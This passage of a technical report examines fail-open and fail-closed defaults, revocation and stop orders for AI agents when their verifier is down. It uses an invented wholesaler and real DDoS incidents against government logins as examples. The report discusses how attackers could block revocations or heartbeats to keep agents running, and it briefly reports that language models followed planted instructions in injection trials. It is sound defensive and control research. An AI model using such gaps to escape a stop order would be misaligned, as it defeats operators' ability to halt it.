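Of 127 networks known to check announcements, only 34 did so themselves. The other 93 relied on checks at the exchange points where networks connect to one another, so one successful attack could affect many networks at once. A verifier for agents would concentrate risk in the same way, since a single outage affects every service that uses it.

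Hlavacek and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit the obvious remedy, which is to treat unknown announcements as invalid. An attacker who blocked one repository could make other networks reject every address it covers, which may be far more than the attacker could hijack under the present rule. If the repository belonged to one of the five regional registries that hand out addresses, the whole internet could be affected. The researchers would let each network choose its own rule, but their main recommendation is to make the repositories harder to knock out, with sturdier hosting and several places to download the same statements from.

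The wholesaler can be stricter than a network operator because refusing agents loses it some orders, but it can still take others by telephone. A network that rejects unknown announcements may lose contact with much of the internet, possibly including the repository it needs to recover.

### Attacks on checks that fail closed

A national login service fails closed by nature. Citizens who cannot log in cannot file a tax return or read their medical records, even if the tax office and the hospital are running normally. Recent attacks on these services therefore help show the kind of attacker a fail-closed check attracts.

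Residents of the Netherlands use DigiD to log in to the tax office, local councils, health insurers and many other services. A denial-of-service attack disrupted it on 30 October 2026, a day before quarterly VAT returns were due, according to Biometric Update's *DDoS attack on DigiD exposes fragility of Dutch government login backbone* (2026). An earlier attack came on 3 March 2025, the first full working day for filing annual income tax returns, and people had submitted about 45,000 problem reports by late morning.

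The attack dates are only weak evidence that attackers choose moments when a refusal does the most harm. State Secretary Van der Burg told the Dutch parliament in October 2026 that DigiD faces such attacks every day and fends off most of them. With daily attacks, some will fall near a tax deadline by chance. A login service already busy with taxpayers may also be easier to overload, which would make attacks on those days more likely to succeed and make the news.

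The attacks varied widely in length. The one on 30 October lasted 87 minutes, from 13:22 to 14:49, according to Hart van Nederland's *DigiD en Belastingdienst kort onbereikbaar geweest na aanval* (2026). DutchNews' *DigiD taken offline for two hours by denial of service attack* reports that another kept DigiD offline for two hours. In January 2025, an attack blocked access for more than five hours, according to DutchNews' *Government login service DigiD frozen in large-scale cyberattack* (2025).

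If attacks of the same lengths hit the wholesaler's verifier, a 120-minute grace period would let every agent with a current verdict keep ordering throughout the two shorter ones. In a five-hour attack, the wholesaler would lose $60,000 in refused orders, instead of the $120,000 it would lose by failing closed from the start. The grace period removes most of a saboteur's gain from a short attack and half the gain from a five-hour one.

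DigiD's record also shows how quickly past rates can become outdated. The service was available 99.93% of the time in 2024 and 99.65% in 2025, so its unplanned downtime rose from about 6 hours to about 31. Through August 2026, availability was 99.57%. These figures combine attacks with other failures, but a plan for 2025 based on 2024 would have assumed about a fifth of the actual downtime. Logius, the agency that runs DigiD, told the Dutch trade publication Computable that since early 2025 attackers had shifted from relying mainly on massive floods of data to more targeted, less predictable attacks that more often hit several places at once.

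An attack on Norway's digitalisation agency, Digdir, in August 2026 was closer to the case of AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *DDoS Attack Hits Norwegian Government Services* reports that it hit both the main public login, ID-porten, and Maskinporten, a system machines use to prove their identity to one another. Digdir's director, Frode Danielsen, said that attacks of this type aim to disrupt services, not to break into them. ID-porten has more than 4.5 million users, according to the news site The Record. Some health services also depend on it, and the authorities warned that online pharmacies and electronic prescriptions might be affected.

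A pro-Russian group called Server Killers claimed responsibility and gave Norway's renewed security cooperation with Ukraine as its reason, according to Fortune's *Pro-Russian group claims credit for biggest-ever hack on Norway government services* (2026). Norwegian officials had not commented on the claim. If the claim is true, the group fits the saboteur's row in the table, because it wanted disruption and had no use for a stolen account.

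Digdir called the attack its largest ever and said it had kept its services running "practically all the time", but in its status update it described short complete outages and longer periods of slow or partial service. Partial service would still help the wholesaler a great deal, because with 60-minute verdicts and 120 minutes of grace, the wholesaler needs only one successful refresh for each agent every three hours.

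The table includes extortionists and rivals because of their incentives, but none of these attacks is a clear example of either. We also cannot learn from these attacks what thieves would do if a check failed open, because a login service lets nobody in when it is down.

A protective rule can also shut out honest users while the service is still running. In November 2026, attackers tried to log in to BundID, the German government's citizen account, with large numbers of passwords leaked from other websites. BundID disables password login for an account after nine wrong entries, so the attempts locked out at least 10,000 real users, according to Biometric Update's *BundID attack hits Germany’s weakest login route, locking out legitimate users*. Officials found no evidence that the attackers had entered any account. The lockouts were probably a side effect, but a saboteur could use the same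 method to lock users out on purpose.

Ptacek and Newsham had warned of this danger in 1998: attackers could turn a detector's automatic defences against legitimate users. The wholesaler would have the same weakness if it suspended an agent after several bad signatures, because anybody can send badly signed orders in a restaurant's name. It should reject those orders and keep accepting correctly signed ones. BundID users who had linked an identity card or a tax certificate could still log in, which is a good reason to give customers a second way to order.

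At least one designer of controls for AI agents has acknowledged that failing closed invites attacks. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) describes a system for agents in hospitals, finance and critical infrastructure. A program in protected hardware checks each action against the current policy. At regular intervals (60 seconds in the hospital example), the program must also confirm through an outside authority that it and the policy are still sound. If it cannot reach the authority in time, it blocks every action until the connection returns.

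Sharma warns that an attacker who can keep the connection cut could halt every agent in the affected area. Sharma proposes backup sites in other regions and several routes to the authority, but accepts that these make such attacks harder without ruling them out. Logius has reported attacks on several places at once, so a backup may not be enough, especially if it shares a network or a hosting company with the main site.

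The threat model in *Sovereign Execution Broker* includes an agent that tries to make changes while the broker cannot reach the revocation service. A broker that fails closed stops that agent, but it also lets an attacker stop all the other agents by cutting off access to the revocation service.

Sharma nevertheless rates the remaining risk from a long network cut as low. That is plausible for the risk that agents act on an outdated policy, but not for the risk that they cannot act at all. In the hospital example, 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, so an hour's cut would hold back 500,000 recommendations. Sharma argues that in safety-critical settings, halting an agent is always better than letting it act on an outdated policy. A doctor can work out a drug dose without the agent, but halting an agent that is monitoring a patient may itself do harm.

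An attacker can also benefit from this design by keeping an old policy in force. An urgent policy change may wait up to 59 seconds for the next check, during which the agents could make about 8,200 recommendations under the old policy. Sharma adds an emergency signal that forces an earlier check, but an attacker can preserve the delay by blocking it. Stored verdicts cause a similar delay, so "none" in the last column of the attacker table is accurate only for services that check every action.

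Sharma tested the logic with a program that explores every state of a small model, including network cuts, and found no forbidden action in 324 distinct states. The model had only one agent, and Sharma has not yet measured the system's speed on real hardware. The test supports the claim that the rule blocks what it should, but doesn't show how a hospital would cope with a sustained attack.

### Whether to publish the policy

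If thieves know that the wholesaler fails open, they know they will gain by attacking its verifier. A default is hard to keep secret, even though secrecy seems useful here. Customers whose agents the wholesaler refused in the last outage, and anyone whose unknown agent it admitted, know what it did. Hlavacek and colleagues worked out from outside which checking program a network relied on and roughly when that program would next refresh its data.

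Secrecy also hinders people who might help find flaws. Ptacek and Newsham complained that the secret designs of most commercial intrusion detectors made it hard for independent experts to look for weaknesses. If the wholesaler published its rule, a customer or a security researcher might notice, for example, that it discards "revoked" verdicts after an hour.

Whether publishing the policy deters attackers depends on the policy. A thief who reads that each agent may place only 20 orders without a fresh check learns that 20 stolen credentials will yield at most 400 orders, however long the verifier stays down. Publishing a rule to fail closed also deters thieves, but saboteurs learn from it that an attack on the verifier will take effect from the first minute. If the policy includes a two-hour grace period, they learn that they must sustain the attack for longer than that. Publishing a rule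 to fail open would probably raise the share of timed outages, and failing open becomes the wrong choice once that share exceeds one in 24. These conclusions are based on attackers' incentives, not on measurements of how attackers respond.

A published fail-closed policy will deter attackers only if they also believe that staff will keep to it under pressure. A thief who has read that Cloudflare's engineers started work on relaxing a fail-closed product in June 2025 may expect the wholesaler to give way too, and keep up the attack until it does.

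Hlavacek and colleagues recommend that networks refresh their data at random intervals. An attacker who cannot predict the next refresh has to block the repository continuously, which is much easier to notice. This works even if the attacker knows the times are random, so the wholesaler can publish the maximum age of its verdicts and still randomise each refresh.

Whether to publish the exact size of the budget is harder to decide. Restaurant chains need to know it to plan for an outage, but a thief who knows it will use all 20 orders for the most expensive goods. If the wholesaler also caps the total value of those orders, it can publish both limits without helping the thief much.

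The published policy is most useful to honest operators. A restaurant that knows its agent may stop working after two hours can keep a phone number ready. An operator who revokes a stolen credential during an outage needs to know how long the wholesaler might still accept it, and whether to phone the wholesaler at once.

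## Keeping a stop order effective across many services

A stop order revokes the credentials of a dangerous agent or group of agents, and should take effect at every service where the agents might use them. An operator can phone one wholesaler about a stolen credential, but not a thousand. During an outage, the order's effect depends on whether each service has chosen to accept or refuse credentials it cannot check, and a service has little reason to consider the others when it chooses.

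### Why each service may fail open

Suppose 1,000 services like the invented wholesaler share a verifier, and somebody issues a stop order for an agent while the verifier is down for an hour. The agent can use what it gains at one service to harm the others, for example by renting computers and attacking other companies from them. Each service that fails open adds $40,000 to the total harm. It bears $4,000 of this, and the other 999 bear the remaining $36,000, or about $36 each. Failing closed costs a service $24,000 in lost orders.

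A service that fails open is $20,000 better off than one that refuses agents, whatever the other services do. But if all 1,000 fail open, each loses $40,000, of which $36,000 comes from the other services' choices. If they all refused agents, each would lose only $24,000. All the services would therefore be better off with a stop order that works, but none gains by refusing agents on its own.

A service has to choose its default before it knows whether an outage will coincide with a stop order. If one outage in 100 coincides with one, failing open causes an average of $400 of harm per service per outage, far less than the $24,000 it saves. The harm in that one outage would have to exceed $2.4 million per service for a common rule to fail closed to be worth its cost. The argument for such a rule therefore depends on agents that can do exceptional harm, or on people who cause outages to escape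 stop orders.

A shared rule to fail closed also lets anyone who can cut off the verifier halt every legitimate agent. That includes outside attackers, the verifier's own staff, its hosting company and any government with power over it. Threshold signing, which requires several parties to approve each revocation, would prevent any one party from revoking an agent alone, but it wouldn't stop anyone from cutting off the verifier.

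### When 5% of services fail open

The damage from a few services that fail open depends on what the agent needs. Suppose 5% of services fail open. If the agent defrauds each shop it reaches, the harm grows with the number of shops, and the stop order still prevents about 95% of it.

But an agent that only needs a computer to run on could use any of 50 interchangeable hosting companies. If each company has a 5% chance of failing open, the chance that all 50 refuse is

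0.95^50 = 0.077, or about 8%.

The agent finds a company to host it 92% of the time, after about 16 attempts on average. For a 90% chance that all 50 companies refuse it, no more than about one company in 475 could fail open.

This calculation assumes that the companies' defaults are independent, which is doubtful. If all 50 used the same software and always failed the same way, the chance that they all refused would be 95%, but in the other 5% of cases the agent could use any of them. Competition could also push a whole industry towards failing open, since a host that refuses agents loses customers to one that doesn't. The chance of 50 refusals would then be close to zero. An agent that can look up which companies fail open also doesn't need 16 attempts to find one.

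Action budgets help less against an agent that uses many services. With a budget of 20 orders, one misused agent can cost the wholesaler at most $1,600, but copies of the agent running at 1,000 such services could together place 20,000 orders, at a cost of $1.6 million.

### Stop messages that arrive too early in the chain

A service that fails open can still refuse a particular agent if it has received the stop order. But the order has no effect at a service it doesn't reach, and even an acknowledged order may not have reached the program that must act on it.

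Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways. Both receivers stored and acknowledged the message, but the researchers had blocked one receiver's link to its gateways. Of 225 calls that relied on the revoked authority, 112 went through and changed files or database records. Those were all the calls assigned to the cut-off gateways, so the rate of about 50% reflects how the researchers divided the calls and is not an estimate of how often real stop orders fail.

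The researchers also ran a test in which an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini chose its own next steps after the revocation. When the revocation message reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the researchers blocked the message, the gateways let through 344 calls, and those calls made 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a message and receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver stores the message. Every gateway must then confirm that it is enforcing the revocation, and no forbidden action may take effect for a set period afterwards. Whoever issues a stop order should therefore count confirmations from the services, not from the system that delivers the messages. The method covers only gateways on a list made in advance, but the issuer of a stop order on the open web may not know every service that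 accepts the agent.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

An agent can instead be allowed to act only while somebody keeps sending it "continue" messages, so that a lost message stops it. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that start helper agents.

The parent agent derives a key for each helper and issues it a credential tied to the parent's own public key. Every 10 seconds the parent signs a heartbeat, a short message containing the number of the current 10-second period. When a helper contacts a service, the service sends it a random number, which the helper signs together with its latest heartbeat. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and rejects any heartbeat more than three periods old.

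To stop all its helpers, the parent simply stops signing heartbeats. If the operator shuts the parent down, the same thing happens. The delay is at most

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error,

which is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds plus any clock error at the recommended settings. In 40 seconds, a misused agent could place 4 orders at the wholesaler, at a cost of $320, compared with $28,800 under a 60-minute verdict.

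The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so an outage at the verifier doesn't affect agents whose parent's key is already stored. The service must refuse agents whose parent's key it doesn't have.

Deochake tested the scheme with five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent stopped, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. The paper's headline figure of a 90-fold improvement comes from comparing 40 seconds with that hour, and the improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold. The tests ran on one workstation or in simulated networks, so they don't show how heartbeats would travel between real data centres.

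The scheme fails closed, so even honest helpers freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Most of those refusals probably involved helpers that missed their first heartbeat, because four random losses in a row should happen only 0.01% of the time. Sending heartbeats by two routes cut wrongful refusals to 0.01%, but that result depends on the routes failing independently. A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance. Three of them would keep the helpers running for another 30 seconds after a lost connection, but also after a deliberate stop.

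Each operator or its parent agent controls the heartbeats for its own agents, so an outage halts only that operator's agents, and no single verifier has power over all agents. But that control also limits the scheme's use for stop orders. If the operator refuses to stop, or a thief has copied the parent's signing key, somebody else must tell every service to reject that key. A safety switch that works against an unwilling operator would need an outside party to send the heartbeats, and an outage at that party would again halt every agent that depended on it.

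Stopping a single helper also looks unreliable. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that helper, but every helper receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could apparently keep running with a copy from another helper.

### Sending stop lists ahead

If an operator won't cooperate, services need to learn of the stop order from someone else. They can query the verifier live, which gives the most recent answer but doesn't work when the connection is down. A signed stop list downloaded in advance still works during an outage, even at a service that fails open.

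The issuer can also send a signed list through several channels, such as the verifier, copies on other companies' servers and direct notices. The service can check the signature, so it doesn't need to trust the channel. Each list needs a serial number, because otherwise an attacker could send the service an old list.

Suppose each channel fails to deliver a new stop order to 5% of services. If the failures are independent, all three channels miss a given service 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000. The chance that all 50 hosting companies have the order is then 99.4%, compared with an 8% chance that all 50 refuse by default, and no one has to turn away honest agents. But lists can't help with an order issued after the last channel has failed.

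*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation as largely unsolved for tokens that agents pass to one another offline. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security events between organisations in near real time. The login server in the gateway tests used that framework, so a service that adopts it still needs to confirm that a revocation has taken effect. The paper, too, suggests an action budget for revocations that arrive late.

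*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) recommends short cache lifetimes for directories that publish keys for many small operators. Singh's own software uses 300 seconds, compared with a day in the Web Bot Auth draft's sample directory. The proposal is an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and Singh has a practical interest in it because he runs such software. He considers pushed revocation notices useful but leaves them out of the draft.

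Shared directories can also make a stop order block the wrong agents. According to Singh, at least one widely used checking program treats all the keys in a directory as a single identity. If a service blocked that identity to stop one dangerous agent, it would also block every other customer of the directory. Singh recommends giving each customer a separate web address. Alternatively, services can identify an agent by its individual key as well as the directory's address.

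### Three verifiers instead of one

When a service has several verifiers, fewer outages force it to use its default. Suppose each verifier is down 1% of the time and has a 1% chance of not yet having recorded a new revocation. The table shows what a hypothetical service gains from three verifiers whose faults are independent.

| Rule at the service | Time without an answer per year | Chance that a newly revoked agent gets in |
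|---|---|---|
| Ask one verifier | 88 hours | 1% |
| Accept "valid" from any one of three | 32 seconds | 3%, if the agent can keep trying |
| Require "valid" from two of three | 2.6 hours | 0.03% |
| Ask all three, and let any "revoked" answer override the rest | 32 seconds | Less than 0.001% |

If approval from any one of the three verifiers is enough, outages become very rare, but a revocation must reach all three before it works reliably. An attacker could leave one verifier running and block only the revocations sent to it.

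Asking all three verifiers and obeying any "revoked" answer looks best in the table, but it triples the number of queries, and one faulty or dishonest verifier could stop any agent. Requiring two approvals prevents a single verifier from doing this, but it increases the time without an answer.

These figures don't hold if a single fault can take down all the verifiers. If all three ran on one cloud company's computers, and that company were down 0.1% of the time, they would all be unreachable for nearly nine hours a year, about 1,000 times as long as the 32 seconds in the table.

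### Work that is already under way

Refusing an agent's next request may not stop what the agent has already started. It may have left an order in a queue, reserved goods, set a timer or given another agent a credential. Suppose a restaurant's agent schedules a delivery for 6:00 tomorrow, and a stop order reaches the wholesaler tonight. If the wholesaler checks credentials only when it first receives a delivery request, the goods will still leave the warehouse.

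*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes how to confirm that no such route remains. A central record first retires the old authorisation, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Each provider then installs a barrier at the point where an action becomes final, and rejects anything that still depends on the retired authorisation. For the wholesaler, that point might be when the goods leave. Each provider must also account for everything it accepted before installing the barrier.

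Two providers can each truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. The procedure therefore gives every handover a unique number and matches the sender's record with the receiver's. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and nobody may treat the agent's work as stopped.

Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang tested their software with actions that were already scheduled when the stop began. Cancellation alone let the action through in both trials, even though the worker program had acknowledged the cancellation. Retiring the authorisation without a barrier also failed in its one trial. When the authorisation was retired and a barrier was installed, the provider's program rejected the action in both trials. These were among 17 local test cases that involved no outside company, so they demonstrate the logic but not how real providers would cooperate.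 The stop order must also reach the provider before a barrier can be installed, so the procedure doesn't solve the delivery problem.

### Which agents should keep working

A stop order can also stop too much. Suppose a delivery-booking agent works for two restaurants, and one of them withdraws its authority. Stopping the agent altogether would harm the other restaurant.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule for such cases. They draw the agents as points and each delegation of authority as an arrow. An agent has authority if a chain of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. When somebody withdraws an arrow,

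agents to stop = agents with a chain before − agents with a chain after.

The booking agent keeps its authority because the second restaurant's arrow still leads to it, and so does any helper that depends on it.

The researchers compared this with the simpler rule of stopping every agent below the withdrawn arrow, using 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent software. In all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another source of authority, VERA kept it running and the simpler rule stopped it. This follows from how the two rules work, so it mainly confirms that the software is correct. How often real agents share helpers is less certain. Of the 18 workflow diagrams from public software that the researchers could analyse, 8 contained a shared agent.

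For a safety switch, stopping too few agents is more dangerous than stopping too many. If an organisation searches only its own records, it can miss a helper agent at another company that depends entirely on the withdrawn authority. This happened in all 880 test cases that crossed a company boundary.

When a stop order covers a group of agents, a service should calculate the effect of all the withdrawals together. If both restaurants withdraw their authority at once, the booking agent should stop, but software that checks each withdrawal separately will find another valid chain both times and let the agent continue. In tests on random diagrams, combining separately calculated results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

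VERA treats any one source of authority as enough, so it doesn't suit an action that needs two approvals. It also determines only whether an agent keeps its authority, not which of its jobs may continue. The booking agent may keep working for the second restaurant while still holding a job that the first one started. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, that job may continue only if somebody explicitly moves it to another authorisation that is sufficient by itself.

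If a stop order targets the booking agent itself because a thief controls it, services should revoke everything the agent is allowed to do, despite the second restaurant's approval.

A stop order is even harder to keep effective when agents can copy or replace themselves. For such agents, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) suggests heartbeats as one way to cut off a whole line of descendants, if the scheme's assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

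### Who could set a common rule

If each service's operator decides alone, it weighs its own $24,000 in lost orders against its own $4,000 of harm. The operator knows its business better than anyone else does, but has little reason to count the harm it causes elsewhere.

A verifier could supply stop lists only to services that agree by contract to obey them, refresh them often and confirm each order. It could stop serving those that break the contract. However, a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one, so several verifiers would probably have to adopt the same terms.

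Some 2026 proposals contain parts of such a rule. Blackburn and colleagues describe a protocol for checking who has authority to act. It limits the age of a stored status report to the lower of two limits, one tied to the transaction's risk and the other to the policy behind the authority. If the first limit is one hour and the second is four, the service must get a new report after one hour. Singh's draft would require directory operators to publish how quickly a revocation takes effect in their directory, but it doesn't specify what services should do when the directory is down.

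An insurer could also have reason to require a common default. If it covered both misuse and lost trade at many services, it would pay for much of the harm that one customer's default caused another. In the example with 1,000 services, an insurer that covered more than 556 of them would want its customers to fail closed during a stop order. If it covered fewer, the harm to insured services from one customer failing open would cost it less than the $24,000 in lost orders.

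Contracts and insurance can work when the harm falls on the services themselves. If it falls on people outside the arrangement, such as patients at a hospital that an agent attacks, all 1,000 services may be content to fail open. Only the law, or the threat of paying damages, would then make them take that harm into account.

*The Revocation Horizon*, an undated essay published by Verik about Deochake's paper, claims that no current regulatory instrument sets a maximum time for a revocation to take effect. Its examples are American standards work and security guidance, and the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. It doesn't examine rules for particular industries, such as banking, so its claim may be too broad.

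In the essay's main example, access tokens stolen in February 2026 led to a break-in at the software company Vercel, which disclosed it in April. A limit on revocation time would probably have shortened those two months very little, because the limit applies only once somebody decides to revoke. Deochake makes the same point about heartbeats, which have no effect until somebody notices the problem and shuts the parent down.

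Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a broader legal system in which governments would support an independent registry that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person, and organisations would admit only registered agents. The system would include a "legal kill switch" for ending an agent's authority. They also argue that a responsible company director could not approve using an unpredictable agent without a way to revoke its authority. That duty falls on the company that deploys the agent, not on a shop that admits another company's agent during an outage.

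A compulsory registry would itself be a verifier that every service depended on. A law creating one would need to specify what services must do when they cannot reach it, and who bears the losses from orders they refuse.

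## Writing a rule for each kind of action, and testing it

The wholesale service has so far applied one default to every request during an outage, although an agent that reads the catalogue can do far less harm than one that changes a customer's bank details. With a separate rule for each kind of action, the service can keep most of its trade and still refuse the few requests that could do serious damage.

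### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

The break-even calculation for agents also works for a single request. Admitting a request is cheaper than refusing it if

p < gain ÷ (gain + harm),

where p is the chance that the request comes from a misused agent, the gain is what an honest request earns, and the harm is what a misused one costs. For the invented wholesaler's orders, at $4 and $80, p must be below 4 ÷ 84, or 4.8%. This is the earlier threshold of one misused agent in 2,400 in another form, because a misused agent orders 120 times as often as an honest one.

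The result is very different for a change of bank details. Suppose a few hours' wait costs an honest customer $1 in inconvenience, and a fraudulent change costs $5,000. The service should then allow the change only if fewer than one in 5,000 such requests is fraudulent, which it can't establish while the verifier is down.

The harm also depends on whether the service can undo the action. An accepted order does almost no harm until the goods leave the warehouse, so the wholesaler can accept it now and cancel it later. Another safeguard, such as a credit limit or a phone call to the buyer, may catch what the credential check would have caught. It helps only if it keeps working during the outage, so a credit check that runs on the verifier's computers would not help.

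*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a rule of this kind for data centres. Agents propose changes, and a simulation of the data centre tests each change before it takes effect. If the simulation is unavailable, the agents may still make changes that neither increase power use, nor move computing work, nor alter network routes, but all other changes must wait. The operator draws up the list of permitted changes when it installs the system and reviews it from time to time, so nobody has to improvise one during a failure.

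*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that maintain software. The agents may collect logs, estimate the impact of a fault or prepare a way to reverse a change without asking. A person decides on any action that has a high impact, has an uncertain result or cannot be reversed.

Besides admitting or refusing a request, a service can admit it with limits, put it in a queue, ask a person, or ask a second verifier. A queue suits actions that lose little by waiting. Asking a person works only for rare requests, because staff have limited time. A second verifier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault.

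The order in which the service tries these options matters. *WirelessOpsAgent* (2026), a design for agents that manage wireless networks, works down a fixed list. It applies a change if all the evidence is current and complete. Otherwise it asks a person if the evidence conflicts, retries if a tool might still answer, holds the change if the information is out of date, and abstains in all other cases. Checking for conflicts before retrying keeps the program from repeating a query until it gets a convenient answer. The wholesaler could adopt the same order, so that an employee investigates if one verifier returns "valid" and another returns "revoked".

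### The wholesaler's table

The table applies these tests to six actions. The figures are invented, like all the others for this service.

| Action | Harm if a misused agent does it | Can the wholesaler undo it? | Other barrier | Rule while the verifier is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the catalogue | Little, though a rival could copy prices | No | Limit on requests per minute | Admit, but show only list prices |
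| Amending an order | Depends on the change | Until the goods leave | Details of the original order | Admit a reduction, treat an increase as a new order, refuse a new address |
| Small order, up to $200 | $80 on average | Until the goods leave | Credit limit and known delivery address | Admit with limits on number and total value |
| Large order, over $200 | $2,000 | Until the goods leave | Phone call to the buyer | Ask a second verifier. If that fails, queue the order, and phone the buyer if the goods must leave today |
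| Changing bank details | $5,000 or more | Rarely, once money has moved | None that is quick | Refuse |
| Cancelling an order | A restaurant without food to serve | For an hour, if the goods stay set aside | Message to the restaurant | Admit, set the goods aside and tell the restaurant |

The rules for orders, amendments and cancellations apply to agents that had a current "valid" verdict when the outage began. An agent the service has never checked can read the catalogue and ask for help. The service refuses every request from an agent with a stored "revoked" verdict.

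The service should sort actions by their effects instead of their names. A thief could use "amend", which sounds harmless, to turn two cases of wine into 200 or to send somebody else's order to a new address. Zhou and Zhang suggest using "effect contracts" for this purpose, which explicitly describe what data a tool can reach, whom it can send the data to and what it can change. The wholesaler would have to update these descriptions whenever its software changed. If a new version of "amend" also let agents alter the payment method, the old rule would allow a change its author never considered.

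Thieves can also split orders. A limit of $200 per order doesn't stop an agent from buying $2,000 of wine in ten orders, so the action budget of 20 orders needs a cap on total value as well, perhaps $1,000 per agent for the whole outage.

The rule for large orders is practical only if few orders are large. Suppose 360 of the 18,000 orders in a three-hour outage, or 2%, are large. If one in six of those must leave the warehouse that day, employees have 60 calls to make. At three minutes each, the calls would take one employee the whole outage. The employee must use the phone number on file, since a thief would put a different one in the order.

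Being able to reverse small orders could also reduce the loss from them. Twenty stolen agents placing 20 orders each can cost the wholesaler $32,000. If only a quarter of those goods have shipped by the time the service can check the agents again, the loss falls to $8,000. A thief who knows this will choose the fastest delivery, so during an outage the service might withhold same-day delivery from agents that have never used it.

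### Actions that stay available when everything else stops

Refusing a request is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A robot moving down a hospital corridor becomes more dangerous if its controls reject a command to stop.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the objects it may carry, the rooms it may enter and the time allowed. One program checks every planned action against the signed mission, and another checks that the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. If the mission check fails for any reason, including a fault in the checking program, the robot may not carry out the action.

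This rule doesn't apply to a few emergency actions that the operator can authorise in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. These actions have their own policy with narrow conditions, so a crash of the mission check doesn't block them. The robot's controller must never carry out the language model's raw commands just because the checking program has crashed.

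An attacker can exploit an emergency set by faking an emergency, which can keep a robot idle without making it do anything unsafe. Chepuri and Srivastava include false warnings among the attacks they consider, and one of their early tests exposed the weakness. The robot should have returned to base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission omitted that condition, so the program allowed the return without it. Once the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

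In 240 attack trials, two language models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials involved no real or simulated robot. Chepuri and Srivastava report no test of the emergency set, so the case for it rests on its logic.

At the wholesaler, the equivalent actions are cancelling an order, pausing a standing order, asking whether an order went through, and requesting a call from an employee. If a restaurant notices that its software is ordering fish every ten seconds, it must be able to stop the orders even if the verifier is down. But a thief with 20 restaurants' credentials could also do harm by cancelling all their deliveries on a Friday afternoon. Under the rules in the table, a cancellation can therefore be reversed for an hour, and the service notifies the restaurant using contact details it already has on file.

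Some designers allow no exceptions for agents they know to be dangerous. In AegisAgent, a program that checks agents' actions, a frozen or revoked agent can't even read data, according to the program's *Fail-closed behavior guide*. This rule is right for a shop, because the restaurant can cancel by phone. For a robot it would be dangerous unless a person could stop the machine by some other route. That route must not rely on the system that has failed, a flaw that Cloudflare's emergency override had in June 2025.

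### Agents caught in the middle of a task

An outage can interrupt an agent between two steps that belong together. Suppose a restaurant's agent wants to replace Friday's salmon with cod. It cancels the salmon at 11:59, the verifier goes down at noon, and the service refuses the order for cod at 12:01. The restaurant now has no fish for Friday, which is worse than if the service had refused both steps.

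The wholesaler can prevent this case by offering a single "replace" action that either happens completely or not at all. For longer tasks, it can let an agent undo what it has just done, or take a step that completes an earlier one as long as the total value doesn't rise. Setting cancelled goods aside for an hour also helps, because the agent or an employee can restore the salmon.

Agents that work together also need a rule for this. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, an agent that loses contact with its coordinator falls back on its latest valid local policy and freezes its proposals at the last arrangement that suited all the agents. This keeps two agents from making conflicting changes, but the last arrangement may no longer be safe. For example, a cooling plan from 9:00 may be wrong by noon on a hot day.

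If the rule is to ask a person, that person may also be unavailable. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* separates two properties that people planning for this tend to confuse. The first is whether a system can run safely, or wait under control, while the responsible person is briefly absent. The second is whether somebody new can formally take over, which means finding out the current state, getting the necessary permissions and stopping high-risk agents. The wholesaler needs the first property when the responsible person is at lunch, and the second when that person resigns. In both cases the wholesaler must set up the permissions beforehand, because the login system may be down too.

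### Requests whose result nobody knows

Connections often break after the agent sends a request but before the reply arrives, so the agent doesn't know whether its order went through. If it tries again, the restaurant may receive 80 cases of fish instead of 40, but if it doesn't, the restaurant may receive none.

Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking the agent's credential blocks another attempt, but doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted or show whether the service carried it out. They distinguish three things a service might be able to do: cancel a pending request, recognise a repeated one, or report what happened to an earlier one. Many services offer only some of these, and each solves a different problem. For example, a service that recognises repeated requests makes it safe to try again, but may not reveal whether the first attempt succeeded.

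The agent gives each order an identifier and reuses it on every retry, so that the service can recognise repeats. Payment systems and databases have long worked this way. Zhou and Zhang point out that it is less reliable with AI agents, because an agent that gets no reply may change its plan. It might split the order for 40 cases into two orders of 20, or switch from salmon to trout. The new orders have new identifiers, so the service can't tell that they replace the old one.

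The wholesaler can reduce this risk by requiring an agent to query the status of any order whose result is unknown before it places another. That query needs to work during an outage, so it belongs with the actions that are always available. The service can answer it without the verifier because it holds its own list of orders.

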